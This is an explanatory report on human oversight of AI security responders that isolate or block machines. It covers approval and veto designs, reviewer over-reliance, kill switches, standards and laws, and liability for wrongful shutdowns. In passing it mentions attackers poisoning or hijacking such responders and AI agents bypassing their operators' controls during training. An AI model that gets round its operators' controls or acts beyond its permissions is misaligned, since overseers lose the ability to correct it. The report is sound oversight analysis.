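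The in-house analyst's example, wrongly locking an account, would do little harm to an office worker, but a researcher with beam time that night would lose the shift. The two analysts could therefore both be right about different accounts.

Most participants wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. Bono's results suggest this arrangement is weak, since analysts accepted about half of the false "malicious" verdicts. More false positives would also leave people less time to check each proposal.

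These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners fear, but much weaker evidence of how often those problems occur. The participants were volunteers with experience of language models. Most were from Western Europe, and the researchers recruited ten of them through their own industry contacts.

### What a reviewer needs

A proper investigation took 30 to 45 minutes at Merced College, so one analyst could do about a dozen in an eight-hour shift. If an AI responder proposed 58 isolations during that shift, the analyst would have about eight minutes for each. A site in this position should reduce the number of proposals before it adds an approval button.

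The reviewer also needs evidence that the model didn't select or write. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries that a language model wrote by itself often left out critical details or contained errors. A reviewer who reads only such a summary can't tell what is missing. The approval screen should therefore show the original log entries and at least one separate source, such as the server's own login records.

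A model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, as one engineer in the interviews pointed out, so asking for an explanation is less helpful than it sounds. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that shows evidence for and against each explanation of an intrusion alert and recommends none of them. Another option is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has looked at the evidence. This can reduce over-reliance, but the paper warns that experienced analysts may then trust the software too little. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the planted attacks, while those who saw a wrong one caught 54%. For a severe action, a site could reasonably require reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, and accept the delay.

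Security evidence alone often isn't enough to tell whether an action is wrong. The SOC manager who worried about skipped reviews also described a model that kept flagging backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers at night. An analyst who didn't know the backup schedule might have made the same mistake. At a laboratory, the screen should show who owns the machine, what experiment depends on it, when the experiment ends and whom to call. For some equipment, the facility's shift operator may be a better approver than anyone in the SOC.

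Reviewers must also be able to refuse without a manager's permission, and refusing shouldn't take more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. A site that lets staff approve with one click but requires a written reason for every refusal pushes them towards approval.

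A site can also use Bono's method to test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that the software can't execute and recording whether the reviewer refuses it. A reviewer who catches half of such errors would approve five wrong proposals in a row only about 3% of the time, so five straight approvals are a strong sign that the review isn't working. The test takes reviewers' time away from real alerts, and staff should know in advance that the site runs it.

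### When nobody answers at 3 a.m.

Whoever configures the software decides in advance what an unanswered request means.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers at 3 a.m. | What can go wrong by morning |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The software does nothing | An intruder keeps working |
| Action with veto | The action takes effect and stays in force | A wrongful containment lasts all night |
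| Temporary containment that lapses unless someone confirms it | The action takes effect and ends at the deadline | Legitimate work stops for a while, and an intruder can resume afterwards |
| Approval by two people | The software does nothing unless both agree | An intruder keeps working even if one person answers |

Requiring approval before the software acts suits equipment for which a wrongful shutdown is worse than leaving an intruder active overnight. The software should page a second person if the first doesn't reply within, say, ten minutes. Some sites may be tempted to let the software act if nobody replies within 15 minutes. At 3 a.m., this only gives staff 15 minutes to veto the action, even if the site's policy calls it approval.

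A veto is useful only to someone who is awake and can undo the action, so a site that relies on vetoes needs either a help line staffed at night or containment actions that cause little disruption.

Temporary containment should expire before a mistaken containment would start to do much more harm, for example before an instrument's buffer fills. An intruder can also wait for the containment to expire, so expiry works best when the software keeps trying to reach people in the meantime and the site can choose a milder restriction to follow the first one.

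Requiring two people to approve an action makes it more likely that a request won't get enough answers in time. If two people are on call and each answers within half an hour 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. With three people on call, at least two answer in time 97% of the time, but a two-person SOC would have to borrow the third person, such as a facility operator.

The second person also refuses some actions that the first would have approved. If each reviewer independently approved 54% of wrongful isolations and 88% of justified ones, as Bono's analysts did with emails, both would approve 29% of the wrongful ones and 77% of the justified ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for shutting off a whole building's network, where a mistake is very disruptive. Two people who read the same summary together are hardly independent, so the second should review the evidence before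 hearing the first's opinion.

Two people can also approve the procedure in advance. One analyst in the interviews said that a playbook at their SOC goes into use only after at least two people have agreed to it. The software can then follow the playbook at night without waking both of them. But the reviewers can't foresee every experiment that will be running when the software uses the playbook, so the playbook still needs a list of machines that the software may not act on.

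### Staged autonomy in the US military

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs shared networks for the US military, plans to move from approval to automatic action in steps. According to MeriTalk, Brian Hermann, who heads DISA's cyber acquisitions, told a conference he would like to automate 75% to 80% of a cyber defender's daily work. At first, people would review and approve AI-written response rules. Later, some of those rules would take effect automatically. Hermann said the Defense Department isn't ready to let AI make defensive decisions by itself at scale, partly because an adversary might poison or hijack the system.

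Approving a rule is a bigger decision than approving a single action, because the rule may trigger hundreds of actions that nobody reviews. Before approving a rule, the reviewer should see which machines it would have isolated over the past few months.

Army Cyber Command has gone further in practice. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, trains agents in a sandbox, which is an isolated test environment, and then lets them work on the Army's part of the military network under human supervision, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said on 12 October that all of this work still had a human in the loop, as MeriTalk (2026) reports. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.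 (This caution applies to the command's network operations; a planned offensive tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).)

A board that approves one task at a time is a sensible model for a laboratory. The daily checks are harder to assess. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If six months is about 125 working days, the agent does more than 60 days of human work every day. Staff who check in once a day can't examine all of that, so they must be looking at samples or summaries. Eubank also said no agent had strayed yet, but the press accounts give no error rate and no count of the actions that people rejected.

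Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, concerns containment more directly. It aims to build the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, which would take defensive actions ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the requirements the Army published in August 2026. Administrators must be able to adjust the confidence needed for each level of response. The system must also keep a complete record of its actions, offer an undo function, and include a "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-tier actions within seconds.

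The kill switch can stop only a pending action, so it is of little use unless the system waits long enough for someone to press it. A site that copies this requirement should also specify how long the system waits. DefenseScoop's account mentions no rule for what happens when nobody responds to a pending action, and a laboratory without night staff would need to add one.

All of this is still a plan. The Army expected to announce two awards, worth a combined $2.6 million, on 16 October, and ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* names the companies as Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. The Army is still working out which actions agents may take, according to The Vanguard USA. The same article quotes an official's claim that the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with about 90% success, but that figure doesn't measure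 how many of the platform's alerts are false.

### A large transfer at 2:10 a.m.

Suppose that at 2:10 on a Saturday morning, a laboratory server holding electron microscope images starts sending data to an unfamiliar outside address at 400 megabytes per second. This could be theft or a routine copy to a partner university that has just replaced its receiving machine. Past alerts of this kind suggest a 30% chance of theft.

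The microscope is in the middle of a long run and writes 100 megabytes per second to the server, which deletes files once the partner has copied them. The server's disk has 1.1 terabytes free. If the software blocks the address and the transfer is legitimate, the disk will fill in about three hours and the microscope will have to stop.

The software instead limits traffic between the server and that one address to 100 megabytes per second, the rate at which the microscope produces data, so a legitimate transfer can keep pace with the experiment indefinitely. A thief would get 360 gigabytes in the first hour instead of 1.44 terabytes. This is reasonable protection for large images. But 360 gigabytes could hold every patient record in a hospital, so a server with such records needs an immediate block.

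The software pages the analyst on call at 2:10 and sets a deadline of 3:10. The analyst phones the microscope's owner on the number in the staff directory, because an intruder may control the owner's email. The analyst asks where the group's data should be going tonight, which the owner can answer correctly only by knowing the destination. If asked whether the transfer is all right, a sleepy researcher may say yes without thinking. If the owner doesn't pick up, the analyst tries a named deputy.

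If the owner names the right partner, and the partner's published contact or the transfer schedule confirms the new address, the analyst removes the limit. If the owner knows nothing about the transfer, the analyst blocks the address at once. Isolating the server would also stop the microscope, so the analyst asks the facility's manager for a second approval before doing that.

At 3:10, neither the owner nor the deputy has answered, and nobody else will be available until 8:10. Silence is weak evidence of theft, because a researcher who had just started a transfer by hand would probably be awake. Suppose that someone would have answered by now in half of the legitimate cases, since many transfers are scheduled, but in only 20% of thefts. The probability of theft is then:

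(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 41%

Letting the limit lapse would be a poor choice because a thief could then take up to 7.2 terabytes by 8:10, while keeping it would only delay a legitimate user. Choosing between the limit and a block is harder, since a thief could still take 1.8 terabytes under the limit, but a block could ruin the microscope run. If the run is worth $8,000, a block is better when losing those 1.8 terabytes would cost more than about $11,700 (8,000 × 0.59 / 0.41, calculated with unrounded figures).

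The site should do this calculation when it sets up the rule, so that the analyst can look up the answer at 3:10. If staff have tested that the transfer software reconnects by itself, a better option is to block the address for two and a half hours, which the disk has room for, and then return to the speed limit until someone arrives.

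## What incident-response standards and laws say about human approval

A site that lets software slow down a transfer without human approval may later have to show an auditor that the rules permit this. This should be fairly easy for ordinary computers, because the main incident-response standards don't require a person to approve each containment action. Guidance on operational technology is much more cautious, and AI laws add duties for some systems.

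### A recommendation and a consideration

NIST's incident-response guide (Nelson and colleagues, April 2025), which replaced a 2012 version, is mostly a long table of outcomes, each with a code. The code for incidents being contained is RS.MI-01. Many of the outcomes have comments, each marked with a letter. R (recommendation) marks something the organisation should do, C (consideration) marks something it should consider doing, and N (note) marks additional information.

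RS.MI-01 asks organisations only to consider configuring their security tools to perform some containment actions automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network for repair. A university that considers this and decides against it has still followed the guide. Manual control is a full recommendation, under which incident handlers should be able to choose and perform containment actions themselves, "instead of or in addition to" the automatic ones.

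Under this recommendation, the site should let people act, but the software doesn't have to wait for their approval. If software disables the researcher's account five minutes after the 2:40 login, and an analyst who wakes up can then isolate the researcher's laptop by hand, the site has followed both comments. It would fall short if only the AI responder could isolate a machine. The passage also doesn't mention reversing an automatic action, so a site that wants supervision with veto has to write that into its own policy.

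The guide leans further towards automation where it recommends checking machines for problems such as malware or missing patches before they get network access, and redirecting affected machines to a repair environment. On a campus where thousands of laptops connect each morning, only software could do this. However, keeping an infected or unpatched laptop off the network is a much smaller step than disconnecting a server in the middle of a job.

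According to the guide by Nelson and colleagues, most incident-response policies specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and an organisation's leaders may keep the decision on high-impact actions such as shutting down a critical service. The guide also recommends that decisions during an incident consider operational and safety risks as well as security. An AI responder doesn't hold a role in the organisation, so the policy should name the person whose authority the AI uses, for example by recording that the SOC manager has authorised it to isolate laptops but not servers.

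Nelson and colleagues also suggest considering how long a containment measure should last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that they remove within two weeks, and a permanent solution. This advice fits well with temporary containment that expires unless someone confirms it.

SP 800-61 doesn't rank actions by how safe they are to automate. The stated reason is that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed publication to cover them. A vendor's claim that its product "follows SP 800-61" is therefore almost no evidence that the product should be allowed to isolate a server.

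### Controls with blanks to fill in

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security measures, called controls. Many controls have blanks that each organisation fills in. NIST also groups controls into low, moderate and high baselines, and an agency picks a baseline according to how much harm a security failure in the system could do. A control outside all three baselines applies only if the organisation adds it.

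The moderate and high baselines include the control IR-4(1), "Automated Incident Handling Processes". A laboratory could satisfy it with an online incident-management system and leave every containment decision to its analysts. The examples that STIG Viewer's *Automated Incident Handling Processes* reproduces are incident-management systems and tools for collecting evidence, such as recordings of network traffic.

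IR-4(5) goes much further. The organisation sets up a configurable capability to disable a system automatically when violations on its own list occur. Under the guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Automatic Disabling Of System*, organisations are to consider whether this conflicts with their plans for keeping operations running. For a transfer server, this is much the same question as the one behind the cost threshold, but without numbers. NIST Mapper shows no baseline for the control, so a federal laboratory can leave it out.

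IR-4(2), on dynamic reconfiguration, covers changes such as new router rules during an attack. According to Open Security Architecture, the organisation specifies both the types of change and the components to which they apply. For example, it could specify null routes like Berkeley Lab's. This control is also outside the baselines.

SI-4(7), on automated response to suspicious events, is the closest the catalogue comes to a rule for AI responders. It requires the monitoring system to notify named staff and take the least disruptive actions that the organisation has chosen for ending the event. NIST's discussion of the control counts a request for a human response as one of these actions. The speed limit on the microscope server would therefore fit if the software also paged the analyst, and so would a request for approval with no action until someone answered. SI-4(7) leaves the choice between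 approval and immediate action to the site, and it too is outside the baselines.

One control in all three baselines, AC-7, requires the system to respond automatically when a user enters too many wrong passwords, for example by locking the account, delaying the next attempt or notifying an administrator. NIST warns that automatic lockouts can deny service to legitimate users and says they are usually temporary for this reason.

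A site that wants approval for certain actions can use another control, AC-3(2), which requires two authorised people to agree before a chosen command runs. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of using it where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

### Who has to follow them

US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their information systems, although they can adapt the baselines. Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Berkeley and Oak Ridge, so those laboratories' duties come largely from their contracts with the department. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, also require contractors to implement SP 800-53.

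The incident-response guide is less binding. NIST wrote it as a guideline for federal agencies, and its use outside government is voluntary. Nelson and colleagues encourage every organisation to adjust its priorities. A federal laboratory that ignored the guide would have to justify that, but automating containment would not breach it, because it has no rule on approval.

For universities, both documents are voluntary by default. A contract to handle sensitive government data can change that for the systems involved. A university can also bind itself through its own rules. For example, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Cybersecurity Control Standards* follow the catalogue's numbering. A network engineer at such a university may have to treat a control as mandatory even though NIST considers it optional.

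ISO/IEC 27035, the international standard for managing security incidents, is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Its first part, revised in 2023, divides the work into five phases: planning and preparation, detection and reporting, assessment and decision, response, and learning lessons. Assessment comes before response, which suits a team that examines each alert, but the standard has no general rule that a person must approve every technical action. A site can make many of these decisions in advance by agreeing which kinds of alert count as incidents and which playbook applies to each. The standard also recommends that the team log its activities for later analysis, and the log should include what the software did.

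### Equipment that must keep running or stop safely

For equipment networks, the standards focus more on what happens to the machinery after an action than on who approves it. They often refer to a safe state, a condition in which equipment is unlikely to hurt anyone or damage itself. An electric furnace usually reaches this state when it is switched off, but a cooling plant may need its pumps to keep running.

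NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, SP 800-82 Revision 3 (2023), adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to OT. Locking an account after failed login attempts is a nuisance for an office worker, but it could be dangerous if it keeps an operator out of a control system during an emergency. The guide therefore offers the alternative of recording the failed attempts and alerting security staff.

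The guide also adds a control on fail-safe procedures, SI-17, to all three baselines. The site has to specify what should happen after particular failures. One of NIST's examples is a loss of communication between important components, which is what isolation causes. Depending on the equipment, the response could be to do nothing, alert an operator or shut a process down. The site should therefore know which response will follow, and have tested it, before it allows an AI responder to isolate a controller.

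The guide recommends a security team that includes control engineers and operators as well as IT staff. It doesn't require the engineers and operators to agree to every containment action, but they are most likely to know whether a pump can run safely without its connection.

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, sets more specific limits on security measures. Part 3-3 defines essential functions as those needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. Security measures must not harm these functions unless a risk assessment supports it. Accounts used for essential functions must not lock, even temporarily, and the functions must continue if the network boundary closes and isolates the control system.

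The last requirement describes what Oak Ridge did in 2011, when staff closed the single firewall and the accelerator kept running. A site that meets it could reasonably let software close the boundary firewall in an emergency, because the operators would still have their controls. The standard does not support letting an AI responder isolate a controller inside that boundary, because the operators may then lose their view of the equipment.

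Part 3-3 also requires that a control system be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state, such as closing a gas valve, if an attack prevents normal operation. People choose that state when they design the system, and nobody has to approve it at the moment of failure. Waiting for approval could be more dangerous than closing the valve. But engineers can test this fixed logic in advance, so the requirement is a poor precedent for letting a language model choose the action.

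IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law, contract or internal policy requires it. SP 800-82 is guidance for federal agencies, but the SP 800-53 controls it builds on can be mandatory for them.

### AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* has the clearest advice on human decisions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight other agencies in December 2025. The nine agencies come from seven countries. The document covers machine learning, language models and AI agents at organisations that run critical infrastructure.

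The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these environments. Their reasons are that a model can invent plausible but false information, and that when AI directly influences equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice.

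"Limit" is weaker than "forbid", and the guidance doesn't specify whether disconnecting a controller counts as active control. Disconnection can take the equipment out of the operators' control, which has much the same effect as a command, although a vendor could argue that it isn't active control because it leaves the controller's settings unchanged. A laboratory would be wise to treat it as active control and require approval before disconnecting a controller, unless engineers have shown that the equipment stays safe without the connection.

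CISA's preferred network design would make automatic isolation harder anyway, because it pushes data out of the equipment network to the AI system and gives the AI no permanent way in. An AI responder outside that network can watch and raise alerts, but it can't send an isolation command to a switch beside the cooling pumps. It could still ask the facility's operator to act, or block traffic at the outer firewall. This design suits most laboratories because it also limits what an attacker gains by taking over the responder.

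CISA includes "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" in its table of possible AI applications, but places it in the business network, several layers above the controllers. The table doesn't cover how much authority such a system should have.

Under the guidance, an AI-enabled process should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should set performance thresholds below which this happens. The incident-response plan should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. A small SOC therefore needs enough skilled staff to cover a night with the AI responder switched off, and vendors' savings estimates may leave out that cost.

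Some of the agencies' advice on records is easy to adopt, such as giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. If an AI responder and three analysts all use an account called "soc-admin", nobody reading the log after an outage can tell which of them isolated the pump controller. CISA's example of an audit trail also includes the time, inputs and outputs of each decision. The agencies also want operators to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true positives, which gives precision.

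The document's guidance is voluntary. Its caution rests on expert judgement, because it contains no experiments on containment and its two worked examples are about predicting when equipment needs maintenance. That judgement is still worth following, since the agencies took a cautious position even after consulting companies that sell AI-based detection, including Darktrace.

### What NIST has not finished

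NIST is also writing guidance on AI and cybersecurity. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An AI responder belongs mainly to the second area, which includes both the opportunities and the difficulties of AI-enabled defence. The first area also matters because the responder itself needs protection.

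This document is a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST then planned a series of working sessions on revising it. In a discussion paper, NIST (2026) scheduled the first session, on the profile's elements and contents, for 28 April. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The next version will be the initial public draft, and even a final version would be voluntary guidance, so the profile is not a requirement.

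The incident-response guide is due for an update. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes two possible parts: Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Participants at the workshop behind the plan warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react.

Part B would help with a gap in NIST's current definition of an incident. If an AI responder isolates a server that policy forbids it to touch, that is clearly an incident. But if it stays within its permissions and isolates a healthy server by mistake, it has acted with the site's authority and broken no policy, so the outage might never enter the incident records. Until NIST settles the matter, a site should require staff to record and review every wrongful containment.

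NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA have issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are for developers of the most advanced models, but a laboratory testing an AI responder can use some of them. One is to confirm that containment has worked before letting agents resume. For example, if a responder isolates a machine outside its trial group, staff should check that the responder's old permissions no longer work before they restart the trial.

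Over more than a decade, NIST's voluntary security publications have often become part of regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq, which suggests that SP 800-239, a draft on AI data centres, could enter contracts in the same way. Supercomputing centres in particular may want to follow the draft, because NIST bases its analysis on high-performance computing.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

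In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It sets extra requirements for high-impact AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure.

Whether an AI responder is high-impact therefore depends on what it can do. Blocking a password guesser for ten minutes almost certainly doesn't qualify, but disconnecting a controller in a laboratory's power system could, if a mistake might injure someone or cut electricity to a critical facility. The same product could take both kinds of action at one site, so the laboratory should assess each kind separately.

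For high-impact uses, the memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring and trained operators. It also requires human oversight and intervention suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and were to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

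These duties do not require human approval before action. An agency could argue that supervision with veto is suitable if staff are on duty and can reconnect equipment quickly. That argument would be much weaker for a controller that nobody watches at night. The memorandum doesn't bind a university that buys a responder for its own network, but a contractor-run laboratory should ask its agency whether the laboratory is using AI on the agency's behalf.

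### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed legal requirements on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias.

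Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to match its risk, context and autonomy. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance, and supervision with a veto could satisfy it if the supervisor can really intervene. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to competent people and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months.

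Many AI responders will escape these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But recital 55 explains that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. (A recital guides the interpretation of a law but doesn't create duties or exemptions by itself.)

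Suppose a research institute in Germany runs a microgrid that supplies electricity to the surrounding district. Software that only detects intruders and cuts off hacked controllers would probably be outside this high-risk category. If the same software also shed load when a transformer overheated, its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity, and the exclusion would probably not apply. The exclusion depends on the software's purpose, not on how much damage a mistake could do, so it doesn't show that the institute's responder is safe. A cybersecurity tool that wrongly disconnects the microgrid's controllers can cause the same blackout as a faulty load-management tool.

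The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A commercial detector that protects a laboratory doesn't qualify just because its users are scientists.

The duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amending law has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A European site buying a responder now could still be using it when the duties start, so it should ask the vendor for the stop function and logs before signing.

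### The documents side by side

The table gives each document's position on automatic containment and human approval. A "voluntary" document isn't binding by itself, but a contract or internal policy may require an organisation to follow it.

| Document | Binding force | Automatic action | Human approval | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 | Guideline for federal agencies, voluntary for universities | Consider it for some containment actions | Not required for each action, but handlers should be able to act manually | Actions taken during the response, protected against tampering |
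| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on federal agencies and, through contracts, many laboratories; voluntary for most universities | Required after repeated wrong passwords; automatic disabling is optional | Optional two-person approval for chosen commands | Logs of events that the organisation selects |
| ISO/IEC 27035 | Voluntary | Permitted | People assess and decide, but no general rule for each action | Log of response activities |
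| NIST SP 800-82 Revision 3 | Guidance for federal agencies, voluntary for universities | Must not disrupt operations; needs fail-safe procedures | Operators and engineers belong on the security team | As in SP 800-53, adapted to the equipment |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary | Must not harm essential functions without a supporting risk assessment | Not required for a predetermined safe state | Security events, in logs that staff can read |
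| CISA and partners on AI in OT | Voluntary | Limit active control by AI; provide a manual or conventional fallback | Human in the loop, especially for critical operations | AI inputs, outputs and times, under a separate AI identity |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, voluntary | Covers AI-enabled defence | No binding position | None binding |
| M-25-21 on high-impact AI | Binding on federal agencies | Permitted with testing, monitoring and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | Impact assessment |
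| EU AI Act | Binding law, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Permitted; tools solely for cybersecurity are not safety components under recital 55 | High-risk systems need effective oversight, including a way to stop them | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |

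## Who answers for a wrongful shutdown

The standards let a site automate most containment, but they don't specify who must answer for a mistake. Usually several people have contributed to the mistake, as an invented case illustrates.

### A ruined week

An energy laboratory is running a seven-day durability test on a fuel cell. One server records the measurements and sends the cell its settings. At 11:36 p.m. on Friday, the sixth day, a new backup program starts encrypting and copying the server's files. The AI responder classifies this as ransomware and isolates the server at 11:40. The fuel cell runs on its last settings for 90 minutes, then shuts down automatically to prevent damage. The test had to run without interruption, so the laboratory loses about $50,000 in facility time, staff time and materials.

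Several decisions led to this shutdown. On Tuesday the vendor replaced the model inside the product and mentioned the change in its release notes. The security team had let the software isolate servers at scores above 0.9 because 80% of such alerts were real under the old model. The team didn't repeat that check for the new model, under which only 50% are real. The security chief had accepted in writing that one isolation in five would be wrong. The analyst on duty received a page at 11:41 with the word "ransomware" and a score of 0.93, but no owner's name, and let the isolation stand. The researcher who owns the fuel cell had ignored two requests to register the experiment. Registering it would have put the server on the protected list.

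A fair way to divide responsibility is by what each party could have changed, given what it knew. The vendor answers for the new model's behaviour and for how clearly it announced the change, but it didn't choose the threshold and couldn't have known about the fuel cell. The security team has less excuse. If waiting for review would cost $20,000 in a real attack, isolating this server requires at least a 71% probability of attack. The old model met that requirement and the new one doesn't, which the team could have discovered by replaying local logs.

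If the model hadn't changed, the isolation could have been one of the errors that the security chief had accepted. Nobody would have broken a rule, but the chief would still have to explain why that loss was worth risking. The chief also let the software isolate servers at night without requiring anyone to phone the owner, although a call within 90 minutes could have saved the test.

The analyst could have reversed the isolation but had almost no information to justify doing so. The owner shares some responsibility, provided the two requests explained what would happen to unregistered equipment. An email headed "annual asset survey" wouldn't be enough. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the security team and its chief. If the owner had registered the server and the software had ignored the protected list, much more would lie with the vendor.

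Finding who was responsible for a wrongful shutdown doesn't determine who pays for it, because the research group and the security team work for the same institution, which can't usefully sue itself. If the group always pays to repeat an experiment that the shutdown ruined, the security team has little reason to estimate the cost of errors carefully. A central fund could pay instead, and the institution could count each payment as a cost of running the AI responder.

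### Public, private and federal employers

US law treats the three kinds of institution differently, and the details vary by state and contract. Many public universities share their state's immunity from lawsuits, so a company that had paid for the fuel-cell test could generally claim compensation only as far as state law allows, often with a short deadline and a limit on damages. If the analyst is a permanent employee, the Constitution may require a public university to give them notice and a chance to respond before dismissing them. Journalists may be able to request the record of the isolation, although many states exempt security information.

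A private university has no such immunity, so the company could sue under ordinary contract and negligence law. The analyst's protection comes mainly from an employment contract and the staff handbook. A private university that wants staff to report their own mistakes should therefore put that protection in writing.

At a national laboratory run by a contractor, the contractor's security team might choose the 0.9 threshold while a federal official formally accepts the remaining risk. Under NIST's risk-management framework, the official who authorises a federal system to operate must be a government employee. A general authorisation to run the network is poor evidence that this official considered automatic isolation, so the authorisation should mention it explicitly.

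The Department of Energy generally reimburses these contractors for the cost of running the laboratory, including many claims by outsiders, with exceptions such as willful misconduct by senior managers. Taxpayers may therefore pay for the lost week. Suing the government is difficult because the Federal Tort Claims Act covers negligence by federal employees and generally excludes contractors. For a visiting group that used the facility for free, another slot is probably more useful than a legal claim.

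### What the vendor's contract leaves out

In its quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike says it typically warrants that its cloud services will perform in line with general industry standards and, in all important respects, with its online help pages. It also generally protects customers against claims that its products infringe someone else's intellectual property. Customers of one managed service, Falcon Complete, get a limited warranty for certain costs of a security breach.

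None of these promises clearly covers the fuel cell, because the software may have worked just as the help pages describe and there was no breach. The last warranty also gives a vendor a financial incentive to have its software isolate more machines, since the vendor pays for some missed attacks but not for wrongful isolations.

Most security vendors' contracts expressly exclude or cap damages of this kind, according to a commentator quoted in the trade magazine Security Management, so a customer could win in court and still spend more on the case than it recovers. A common cap is the fees paid over the past year. If the laboratory pays $30,000 a year, it could recover at most $30,000 of its $50,000 loss, and nothing if the contract also excludes lost data and interrupted work. Banks may also shift such losses to customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from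 an AI agent with the customer.

A small university is unlikely to get a large vendor to remove its cap. It has a better chance of getting advance notice of model changes, the right to keep an old version while it tests the new one, and a full copy of the logs. In the fuel-cell case, those terms could have prevented the loss.

### Delta against CrowdStrike

The lawsuit most similar to a wrongful shutdown case concerns CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and sued the company in a Georgia state court that October. On 16 May 2025, the judge dismissed part of the suit and let the rest continue. According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026, discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) was still under way. No court had by then decided whether CrowdStrike owed Delta anything.

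Press accounts give very different impressions of the 2025 ruling. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta can pursue much of its suit, including the claim of gross negligence. That claim matters because many US courts won't enforce a damages cap against gross negligence. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasises what Delta lost, which includes a product-liability claim that Delta had already withdrawn. The judge also dismissed the part of the fraud claim based on statements made before the companies' June 2022 contract, and was sceptical of some of Delta's attempts to get around the contract.

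CrowdStrike has sued Delta in return, blaming the airline's own negligence for the scale of the cancellations. A laboratory could face a similar argument about its unregistered server and its failure to phone the owner.

One important difference between the fuel-cell case and Delta's is permission. According to the aviation news site ch-aviation, CrowdStrike argues that its contract authorised it to update Delta's systems, while Delta alleges unauthorised access. The laboratory chose to switch on automatic isolation, so it would struggle to call the isolation a trespass.

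The laboratory would also find it harder to prove a defect. An update that crashes more than 8 million computers is plainly faulty, but an AI responder that acts on an 80% probability will be wrong in one case out of five even when it works as intended, so a single wrongful isolation proves very little. The laboratory would need evidence of the error rate, and the vendor would reply that the customer chose the threshold. The laboratory's best argument is that the vendor changed the model with little or no notice, because that makes the case more like Delta's.

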